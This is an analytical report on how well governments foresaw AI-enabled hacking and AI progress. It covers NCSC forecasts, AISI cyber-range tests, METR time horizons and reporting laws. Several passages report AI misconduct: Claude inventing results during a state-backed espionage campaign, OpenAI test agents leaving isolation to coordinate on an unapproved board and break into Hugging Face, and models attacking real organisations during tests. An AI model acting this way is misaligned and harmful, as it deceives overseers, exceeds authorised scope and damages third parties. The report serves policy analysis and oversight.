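In November 2025, six months after the second forecast, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to run an espionage campaign. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few of them.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check what it reported. Some security specialists complained that Anthropic had released no technical evidence that others could use to verify its account.

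If the account is accurate, the NCSC's sentence about people remaining in the loop was still true, but it covers both a hacker who approves every command and one who makes half a dozen decisions and leaves the rest to a machine. If human labour limits how many organisations a group can attack, a group whose members do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work could run five to ten times as many operations. The gain is probably smaller, because checking for results the machine has invented takes time and the decisions left to people may be the hardest part.

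The NCSC had also expected only highly capable states to make full use of AI in advanced operations, because of their investment, data and expertise. Anthropic describes a state group that rented a commercial product. Claude worked on nearly every stage of the operation, including moving through networks, so the NCSC's January 2024 forecast of "minimal" help with lateral movement was probably too low, even for the two years it covered.

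### AISI's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, often before their release. It measures the length of a hacking task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. In late 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. In early 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and by May the newest models were ahead of even that faster trend.

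The choice of doubling time makes a large difference to planning. In the 19 months from the NCSC's second forecast in May 2025 to December 2026, the length of task AI can complete would grow about fivefold if it doubled every eight months, and about sixteenfold if it doubled every 4.7 months. An analyst who used the slower rate in May 2025 would have expected less than a third of the growth implied by the faster one.

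Task length measures performance on single exercises, but a real intrusion is a chain of them. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from first contact to full control. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, became the first model to complete all 32. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

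Simple arithmetic helps explain why success on a chain of steps can arrive suddenly. If an attempt ends at the first failed step and each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, the model completes all 32 steps in 0.9³² of its attempts, or about 3 per cent. If the chance per step rises to 98 per cent, it completes them in 52 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can retry a failed step. Still, someone who tracked complete attacks would have seen a much larger and more sudden improvement than someone who tracked single steps.

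The network was small and weakly defended, with no security staff to notice an intruder. AISI said it could not tell from this whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

### The reaction to Mythos

Ministers and officials made stronger claims than AISI. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the British security minister Dan Jarvis said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself, some of which experts and automated tools had missed for more than twenty years. The site described AISI's assessment as "more measured".

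In May a Pentagon official, Paul Lyons, called Mythos "a watershed moment for all of us" at a breakfast in Washington, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. Nick Polk of the White House budget office pointed out that an attacker has to get into a network before he can exploit the flaws inside it. Travis Rosiek spoke for Rubrik, the data-security company that hosted the breakfast, which sells systems for recovering from attacks. He said that AI would give anyone with an internet connection the tools of a nation state, and that even fully patched organisations would not be safe.

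The most dramatic claim came in June, and outsiders could not check it. Euronews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI found flaws in classified US systems within hours* (2026) attributed the story to officials. It goes back to Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who was passing on an account of a test that others had run. A second Euronews headline, for sharing online, said instead that Mythos had "cracked" the systems.

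A team that gives a model a system's code and asks for weaknesses will often get a long list, some of it trivial. Breaking in from outside is much harder. Without knowing which of these the testers did, or how serious the flaws were, one can conclude little from the word "hours".

By then, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, an Amazon threat-intelligence report had persuaded the Trump administration to place export controls on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic responded by shutting down access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and said the government's decision was based on a misunderstanding. The dispute was unresolved in late June.

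CyberScoop also points out that older Claude models and Chinese open-weight models could already do what the Amazon report described. If so, the ability was real, but the model the government restricted was not the only one that had it. Officials may still have had a good reason for the controls that they did not publish. But restricting an American model does not stop anyone from using a Chinese one with the same ability, and it also took Fable 5 away from defenders who had been using it.

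### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They predicted that frontier AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

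It is unclear what the agencies' timeline refers to. CyberScoop took them to mean that hacking abilities like those of the restricted models would be widely available to the public within the year, but their words could also mean only that the best models would become much better at hacking. They named no event and used no term from the yardstick, although one of the signatories, Richard Horne, runs the NCSC. The statement is a call to action, and its vagueness makes it less likely to turn out wrong.

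If the agencies meant the best models, AISI's later tests support them. If they meant public availability, whether they were right depends on how far downloadable models trail restricted ones. CyberScoop puts the lag at six to eight months, and Edwards and Emberson's average for 2026 was four months. On those figures, downloadable models should have matched Mythos between August and December 2026. But those lags describe general ability, and CAISI had found DeepSeek's models furthest behind in software engineering and hacking, so the date for hacking could be later.

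In the statement, the agencies also advised company boards to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who can access important machines and rehearse for a breach. They conceded that these actions were not new but called them urgent.

### Does AI favour the defenders?

In January 2024 the NCSC expected defensive uses of AI to offset the threat, but said nobody yet knew by how much. There are good reasons to expect this. The owner of a system can examine its code at leisure, which an attacker often can't. Once a software maker fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is safe from it, so one discovery can stop many attackers. AI companies can also give defenders a head start by letting them use a model first, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber Program do.

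There is some evidence that AI can help defenders. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the NCSC used frontier AI to search the British government's own code and found hundreds of potential problems, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, an account by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. If Mythos found thousands of old flaws, as Jarvis said, the owners of the affected software can now repair them.

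Once a flaw is found, however, attackers have an easier job than defenders. A defender has to write a fix, test it, and persuade thousands of organisations to install it, some of which run machinery they can hardly ever switch off. An attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't installed the fix. The update can even help the attacker by showing where the flaw was. The NCSC wrote in May 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

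The benefits are also uneven. The NCSC gave only a remote chance that everyone would have defensive AI by 2027, and almost no chance of avoiding a "digital divide" between organisations that keep up and the larger number that don't. A bank with its own security engineers may well end up safer than it was before AI, but a small hospital with old equipment probably won't, even if defences work on average.

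### Zero Energy

After Mythos completed "The Last Ones", AISI built harder networks. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does sensitive research. AISI gave it much stronger defences and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the network in every run that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

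Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI gave the models only a goal, and they did original research to reach it, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

AISI attached many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public could not have got the same results just by asking. The network had automated protection but no security team, and one important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies now use.

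Some of these conditions made the test too easy, but Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may still be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. In his own post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (Haigh, 2026), he tells every organisation that the balance of risk has changed.

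### Real attacks in 2026

The NCSC's annual review of 3 November 2026 covers the twelve months to the end of August. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), the NCSC saw AI used in real attacks during that time, but none of that use enabled a new class of attack. Most successful intruders still relied on known flaws, weak passwords and deception. In May 2025 the NCSC had called a similar outcome highly likely.

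The number of incidents did not rise either. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 337 attacks needed the NCSC's support in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant. POST, the research office of the British Parliament, gives figures of 429 and 204 for the year before, so the total fell by about a fifth and the number of nationally significant attacks by about three-fifths.

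In 2025 the NCSC was almost certain that AI would make threats more frequent and more intense, but its incident count does not show this. The count doesn't establish that AI made Britain safer, because the NCSC may have changed how it sorts incidents, and it sees only those that somebody detects and reports. Attacks on a few large companies can also do more damage than a hundred smaller ones.

Later reports may change this. HeadTopics' *Cybersécurité IA*, an automatic summary of a Belgian broadcaster's story, mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on a British ministry, the Canadian government and the European Commission. This is weak evidence, because the summary may be inaccurate and "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a better-written email to a campaign like the one Anthropic described.

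### Did the forecast of 2025 fail?

The NCSC's statement that the "development" of fully automated attacks was unlikely has two possible meanings. If it means that no system able to carry one out would exist, the forecast looked very doubtful by December 2026, because two models had done so in a simulation with no known way in. A defender of the NCSC could reply that an attack is not "advanced" until it gets past people who are trying to stop it, and AISI has not shown that.

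The next sentence, about skilled people remaining in the loop, suggests that the NCSC was thinking of real attacks by hackers. If so, the forecast has held up in the cases that are publicly known in any detail. It doesn't cover AI agents that attack without a hacker's instructions, because the NCSC considered only human attackers, namely states, criminals and activists. The government now treats uncontrolled AI agents as a threat, and in October 2026 it committed £40 million to a unit that will monitor and respond to them.

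"To 2027" is ambiguous as well. The period may end in a few weeks or run until the end of next year.

One fully automated attack would not prove the NCSC wrong either. If its analysts are well calibrated, roughly three in ten of the events they call unlikely should happen. If they had said "remote chance", a single case would be strong evidence against them. Their odds do now look too low, because models improved faster than AISI itself was estimating in late 2025. In hindsight "realistic possibility" seems a better choice, though it is only one band higher.

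The NCSC's warning that technical surprise was likely has held up best, but it was of little use. A hospital can't prepare for an unspecified surprise, and the NCSC didn't say what kind it had in mind or list any signs that would mean its forecast on automation needed revising. One obvious sign would have been a model completing a long simulated attack without help, which AISI could have reported to the NCSC the day it happened.

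The NCSC revised its views, but slowly for such a fast-moving subject. Its first two assessments came sixteen months apart, and its third, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), came eighteen months after the second. Horne gave an interim judgement in June, in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, he said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws at scale across critical infrastructure.

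The funding came later still. By early November, about seventeen months after the May 2025 forecast, the government had announced commitments totalling £314 million, including £120 million for AISI and £70 million for a centre to track vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Officials could reasonably have spent some of it earlier given a one-in-three chance, particularly since much of the recommended work, such as replacing obsolete systems, would also have helped against ordinary hackers.

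The new forecasts are bolder. The NCSC now calls it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays.) The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* quotes Horne as saying there is a real prospect of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months. In the annual review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency still expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' goals.

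The rise in incidents will be easy to check if the NCSC keeps counting in the same way. The ransomware forecast will be harder to check because victims usually can't tell how much of an attack AI carried out. Anthropic could estimate that for the 2025 campaign only because the hackers were using its service. When hackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no one else has a record of what the model did.

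## How can governments see AI progress coming?

In November 2023, less than three months before the NCSC published its first forecast, the British government founded an institute to stop AI from catching it unprepared. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The comparison fits better than she may have intended, because Washington had expected a Soviet satellite but not the public's reaction to it, and ChatGPT was an easier-to-use version of a kind of model that OpenAI had been selling for more than two years.

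The UK's AI Safety Institute was set up to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. Its evaluations were meant to give early warning, but it would not regulate companies or decide whether they could release a model, and companies would share information with it voluntarily. It is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, and its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The new mission no longer mentions surprise and is easier to meet. Testing current models is a good way to understand the risks they pose, but early warning requires a measurement that changes well before a dangerous ability arrives.

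### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures AI progress in hours of skilled human work, a unit that a minister can understand. METR collects programming, machine-learning and hacking tasks that a computer can mark, and pays professionals to attempt them. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks for each model, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

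METR then fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which in a slightly rearranged form is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would complete half of 12-hour tasks, about 40 per cent of 24-hour tasks and 80 per cent of tasks that take about 70 minutes. These are the times a person would need, and the AI usually takes several times less.

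When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The first five values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The last two come from METR's later updates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
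|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The doubling time is 196 days if the series begins in 2019, 131 days if it begins in 2023, and 89 days if it begins in 2024. Opus 4.5 was about five doublings short of a month of full-time work. An official counting from its release would expect a model to reach that level in February 2027 at the fastest rate and in July 2028 at the slowest.

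In 2026 the models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure them well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were expected to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had successfully timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. None took more than 30 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

When a model passes nearly every task, its time horizon depends largely on a few tasks and some statistical choices. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 when METR left out the public tasks, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. When METR counted all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 instead of rising, because fewer failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper. In March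 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

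Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This suggests that METR's chart overstates the progress made between GPT-4 and early 2025 compared with later progress.

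METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026, with tasks that take people far longer and some that are open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". In *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America relays an MIT Technology Review report that progress on tasks a computer can check is still exponential, while models remain weaker where success depends on judgement.

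Companies' own records show the same gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Those figures put the 50 per cent horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, at about three hours at most for work inside OpenAI. METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for a model from the spring. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's chart badly misrepresents both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

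Naam is right about the level, since METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than real work. METR also says that its horizon describes what a newcomer to a project could do, which is much less than an experienced employee could do in the same time. The growth rate is less clear. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks. In October they did better than that on four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the length of task they could manage at that level of reliability had more than doubled in seven months. Naam's complaint about slow growth concerns the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, which grew much more slowly.

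### How quickly tests wear out

Any fixed test has a maximum score, and as a model's ability rises, its score usually follows an S-shaped curve like the one METR uses. If ability rises by equal steps, the score might go 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and then 98 per cent. An official who saw only the first two scores would think that little was happening, and one who saw only the last two would think that progress had nearly stopped. The test is informative only in the middle of its range, and a fast-improving model passes through the middle quickly.

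MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when the best model answered about 44 per cent correctly. GPT-4 reached 86 per cent in March 2023. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, followed in November 2023. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent and specialists about 65, but ten months later OpenAI's o1 scored about 78. METR released its enlarged set of tasks on 29 January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the set "nearly saturated". These examples show that a government can't rely on one test for long, although the tests started at different levels of difficulty and so don't prove that tests in general wear out faster than before.

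Evaluators can write harder tests, as AISI did with its simulated networks, but this gets expensive. Timing one person on each of 100 tasks that last a working week would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and some of the people would fail. Evaluators can also combine many tests into an index. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models that have taken several benchmarks, so its index can keep rising after scores on any one benchmark have reached their maximum. This works only while some benchmarks in the index are still hard.

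### Chips, money and prediction

Spending is one of the earliest signs an outsider can see. A company has to order chips, find a site and arrange an electricity supply long before it trains a model there, and listed companies tell investors what they plan to spend. Governments can use this information to estimate how large the next training runs could be, but not what they will achieve. Much of the hardware will also be used to run models for customers instead of training them.

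Anyone tracking only hardware would have missed an important change in 2026. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

A better spending indicator might be how much AI a company's own researchers use, though governments know OpenAI's figures only because the company chose to publish them. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, more than double the September figure.

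OpenAI has also proposed that companies report a measure called perplexity. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is when predicting text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, it is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. Perplexity falls as the model improves, whether through more chips, better data or better methods, so it reflects efficiency gains that a count of chips would not.

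The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but has two objections. Companies divide text into pieces differently and test on different texts, so their numbers are hard to compare. The measure also doesn't capture gains from any later training. On OpenAI's graph, perplexity differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later and is far more capable. A government that had relied on perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

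### Looking inside the companies

Governments can see what is coming most directly by testing models before their release. AISI often does this, and for some subjects only a government can, because an evaluator needs secret knowledge about weapons to judge whether a model's advice on them is good. But AISI depends on companies to provide the models, and these tests cover only what a company is about to sell. Developers can use their best models privately for months, including to build the next ones.

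METR's study of Anthropic shows how incomplete a picture of AI progress public models can give. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. Anthropic had three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump.

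Staff who used the best internal model told METR in informal polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But a company whose staff really did 12 times as much useful work would presumably have sped up by more than a factor of two. The rate at which models improve is a safer measure than staff's own estimates of their productivity.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that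 publishing what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster".

That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a government that can protect secrets. METR is a non-profit, so officials who read its report get the same censored version as everyone else, unless Anthropic tells them more.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it may have welcomed a finding of rapid progress.

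In September Anthropic separately committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could follow a model throughout its development, whereas METR did a single study over eleven weeks. The White House accord that six technology companies signed that month also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

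### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission can receive the notice before the model exists.

The threshold would have missed DeepSeek V3, however. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token of text. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, so

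6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model as risky, but somebody first has to notice it. If the computing needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a model that only just crosses the line today will have an equal well below it next year.

In the United States, the compulsory duties come from state laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office, normally every three months, summaries of how they assess the risk of catastrophe from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

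| Arrangement | What a government can learn before release | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's testing (voluntary) | How a nearly finished model does on AISI's tests | Models that the company keeps for its own use |
| METR's study of Anthropic (voluntary) | How fast unreleased models are improving | The evidence that Anthropic removed |
| EU AI Act | That a training run has passed, or will pass, a certain size | What the model can do |
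| California's SB 53 | The developer's own view of the risks of its internal models | Risks that the developer has not assessed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Progress that causes no incident |

OpenAI wants the law to go further and make companies measure and report how much AI is speeding up their own research. California's summaries come closest to this, but they cover risk rather than the speed of research, and they go to a state office that mainly responds to disasters such as fires and earthquakes. They may not reach anyone in Washington who could act on them.

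### What developers know about their own systems

Reporting rules rely on developers knowing what their AI systems can do, which an incident in July 2026 called into question. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

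METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI was running the test and could presumably have read every message, but the victim knew about the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents had carried it out.

Other delays were longer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured hacking tests. The tests went back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. OpenAI's agents probed American government websites during the summer, but the company did not disclose this until late September, the Associated Press reported. A company may know of an incident for some time before announcing it, so these delays do not show how long the incidents went unnoticed.

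The legal deadlines do little about slow discovery. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in danger, counted from when the developer discovers it. A company that notices a break-in three months late can still report it on time. Apart from certain cases of deception, the law covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is hurt, so it may not apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

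Developers are also unsure how capable their models are. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

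A minister who read only the public version of the Risk Report would have concluded that Anthropic's models had not yet crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. The public version could have given the wrong impression without anyone being dishonest. A company reporting an estimate of 1.9 with an error of several tenths can truthfully say "not yet", but readers cannot tell from that how close it was.

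### A worked example of lead time

METR's published dates can be used to calculate how much warning an indicator would have given. Suppose an official had decided in 2025 to begin preparing as soon as METR measured a time horizon of four hours, to be ready when models reached sixteen. Sixteen hours is not a known danger point, but the example uses these two levels because both have dates.

The alarm would have gone off on 19 December 2025, when METR published a time horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on its original set of tasks. Sixteen hours (960 minutes) is 3.3 times as long, or 1.73 doublings, which would take 340 days at METR's headline rate of one doubling every 196 days.

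| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| METR publishes 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5, and the alarm goes off | 19 December 2025 |
| Sixteen hours expected, if horizons double every 89 days | Late May 2026 |
| METR publishes at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 |
| Sixteen hours expected, if horizons double every 196 days | Late November 2026 |
| A response that takes 17 months, begun when the alarm went off, is ready | May 2027 |

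The official would have expected about eleven months and got less than five. METR had evaluated Mythos Preview in March, so the capability existed even earlier, about three months after the alarm. The British government took roughly 17 months to announce new funding after the NCSC's forecast of May 2025. On that schedule, the response would have come a year too late.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member describes making a similar mistake in a forecast from early 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and past growth implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within a month, the forecast already felt much too conservative.

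For 17 months' notice, the official would have needed to lower the threshold to a horizon of about two and a half hours if the horizon doubled every 196 days, or to 17 minutes if it doubled every 89 days. Few ministers would spend money because a program could complete 17-minute programming tasks half the time, and a year later most would still be calling it a false alarm. Responding faster would help more than lowering the threshold, since a plan that took four months to carry out would have been ready before METR's May figure even with the alarm set at four hours.

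### Can AI give the warning?

Governments might use AI to read the signs of progress faster than people can. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect AI to improve every method of foresight they recommend. It could scan papers and patents, generate more scenarios than a human team would, and rerun wargames many times to look for patterns across them, doing in minutes what now takes people days or months. They think this would leave more time to prepare decision makers.

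Joel Brenner of MIT, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, is more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), he argues that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasts but will not eliminate strategic surprise. He gives his reasons more briefly in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026).

Forecasts can fail because data is missing. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts relied on precedent, and the Soviet Union had never put such missiles abroad in that way. Brenner thinks an AI system that has learned only from the past would tend to make the same mistake. Secrecy rules also keep some data from such systems, and rivals will use AI to feed them large amounts of false information.

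Brenner also doubts that better analysis can persuade people whose minds are closed. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame of an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. A modern officer could run that game on an AI system in an afternoon without anyone's permission, which supports Langan Riekhof and Lin's view, but the senior officers in 1941 could still have ignored the result. Brenner expects agencies to have competing AI systems that disagree, and warns that if the systems did agree, the false confidence would make surprise more likely.

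His deepest objection is that the future is not yet settled. Small errors in measuring current conditions grow until a long-range weather forecast is useless. Politics is even harder to forecast because governments, unlike the weather, react to forecasts and to one another. If one government moves its army in response to a warning, for example, the enemy may act differently.

This objection is much stronger for an attack than for a technology. Egypt's decision to cross the Suez Canal in October 1973 depended on a few men who could change their minds, whereas the time horizon of AI models has grown fairly steadily through dozens of separate company decisions. Missing data is the greater obstacle to forecasting AI. METR based its conclusions about Anthropic largely on evidence that the company then removed from the report, and a system that reads only public documents could not recover that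 evidence.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Brenner agrees that AI can lengthen warning times, though he mentions only hours and days, and Langan Riekhof and Lin say that eliminating surprise is impossible. An extra day greatly helps an army that expects an invasion, but is of almost no use to a ministry that needs 17 months. For technology, any useful gain would have to come from recognising early which of many developments matters, and Langan Riekhof and Lin call sorting through the data the fundamental challenge.

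The evidence so far is that AI is poor at working out what governments should watch for. In its November update, METR asked models to do a similar task, designing new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that they did badly on open-ended tasks. AI could improve at these tasks within a year or two, as it has at many others, and METR's staff would be among the first to notice.

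## How can misuse of AI be noticed early?

METR's and AISI's tests measure what a model can do. Harm also requires someone who wants to cause it and has access to the model, and a victim with weak defences. A government that watched only capability would learn little about when harm will start or whom it will affect.

National security analysts often write risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies this formula to AI and splits threat into actors, intentions and capabilities. Because the terms multiply, a mediocre model used by thousands of fraudsters can pose a greater risk than a very capable one that nobody wants to misuse. The formula is only a rough guide, since AI may raise all three terms at once.

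Evidence of capability, access, intent and harm also comes from different sources. Tests show what a model can do, often before it is on sale. Release dates and download counts show who has access. Evidence of intent is mostly in private messages, including what people type into a chatbot. Harm shows up last, in complaints to the police, bank records and hospital admissions.

How soon misuse follows a new AI capability depends on the crime. Swindlers were running romance scams long before AI. All they lacked was a cheap tool that wrote fluently in the victim's language, so harm could follow soon after they got one. People who want to make a biological weapon are rare and hide their plans. Years could pass between a model becoming able to help them and one of them asking it to.

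### A forecast from 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) lists many ways that people might misuse AI. Its 26 contributors drew on a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier.

They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and warned that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts. Scoring the scenarios as forecasts is therefore a little unfair, but few other warnings about AI are as old or as specific.

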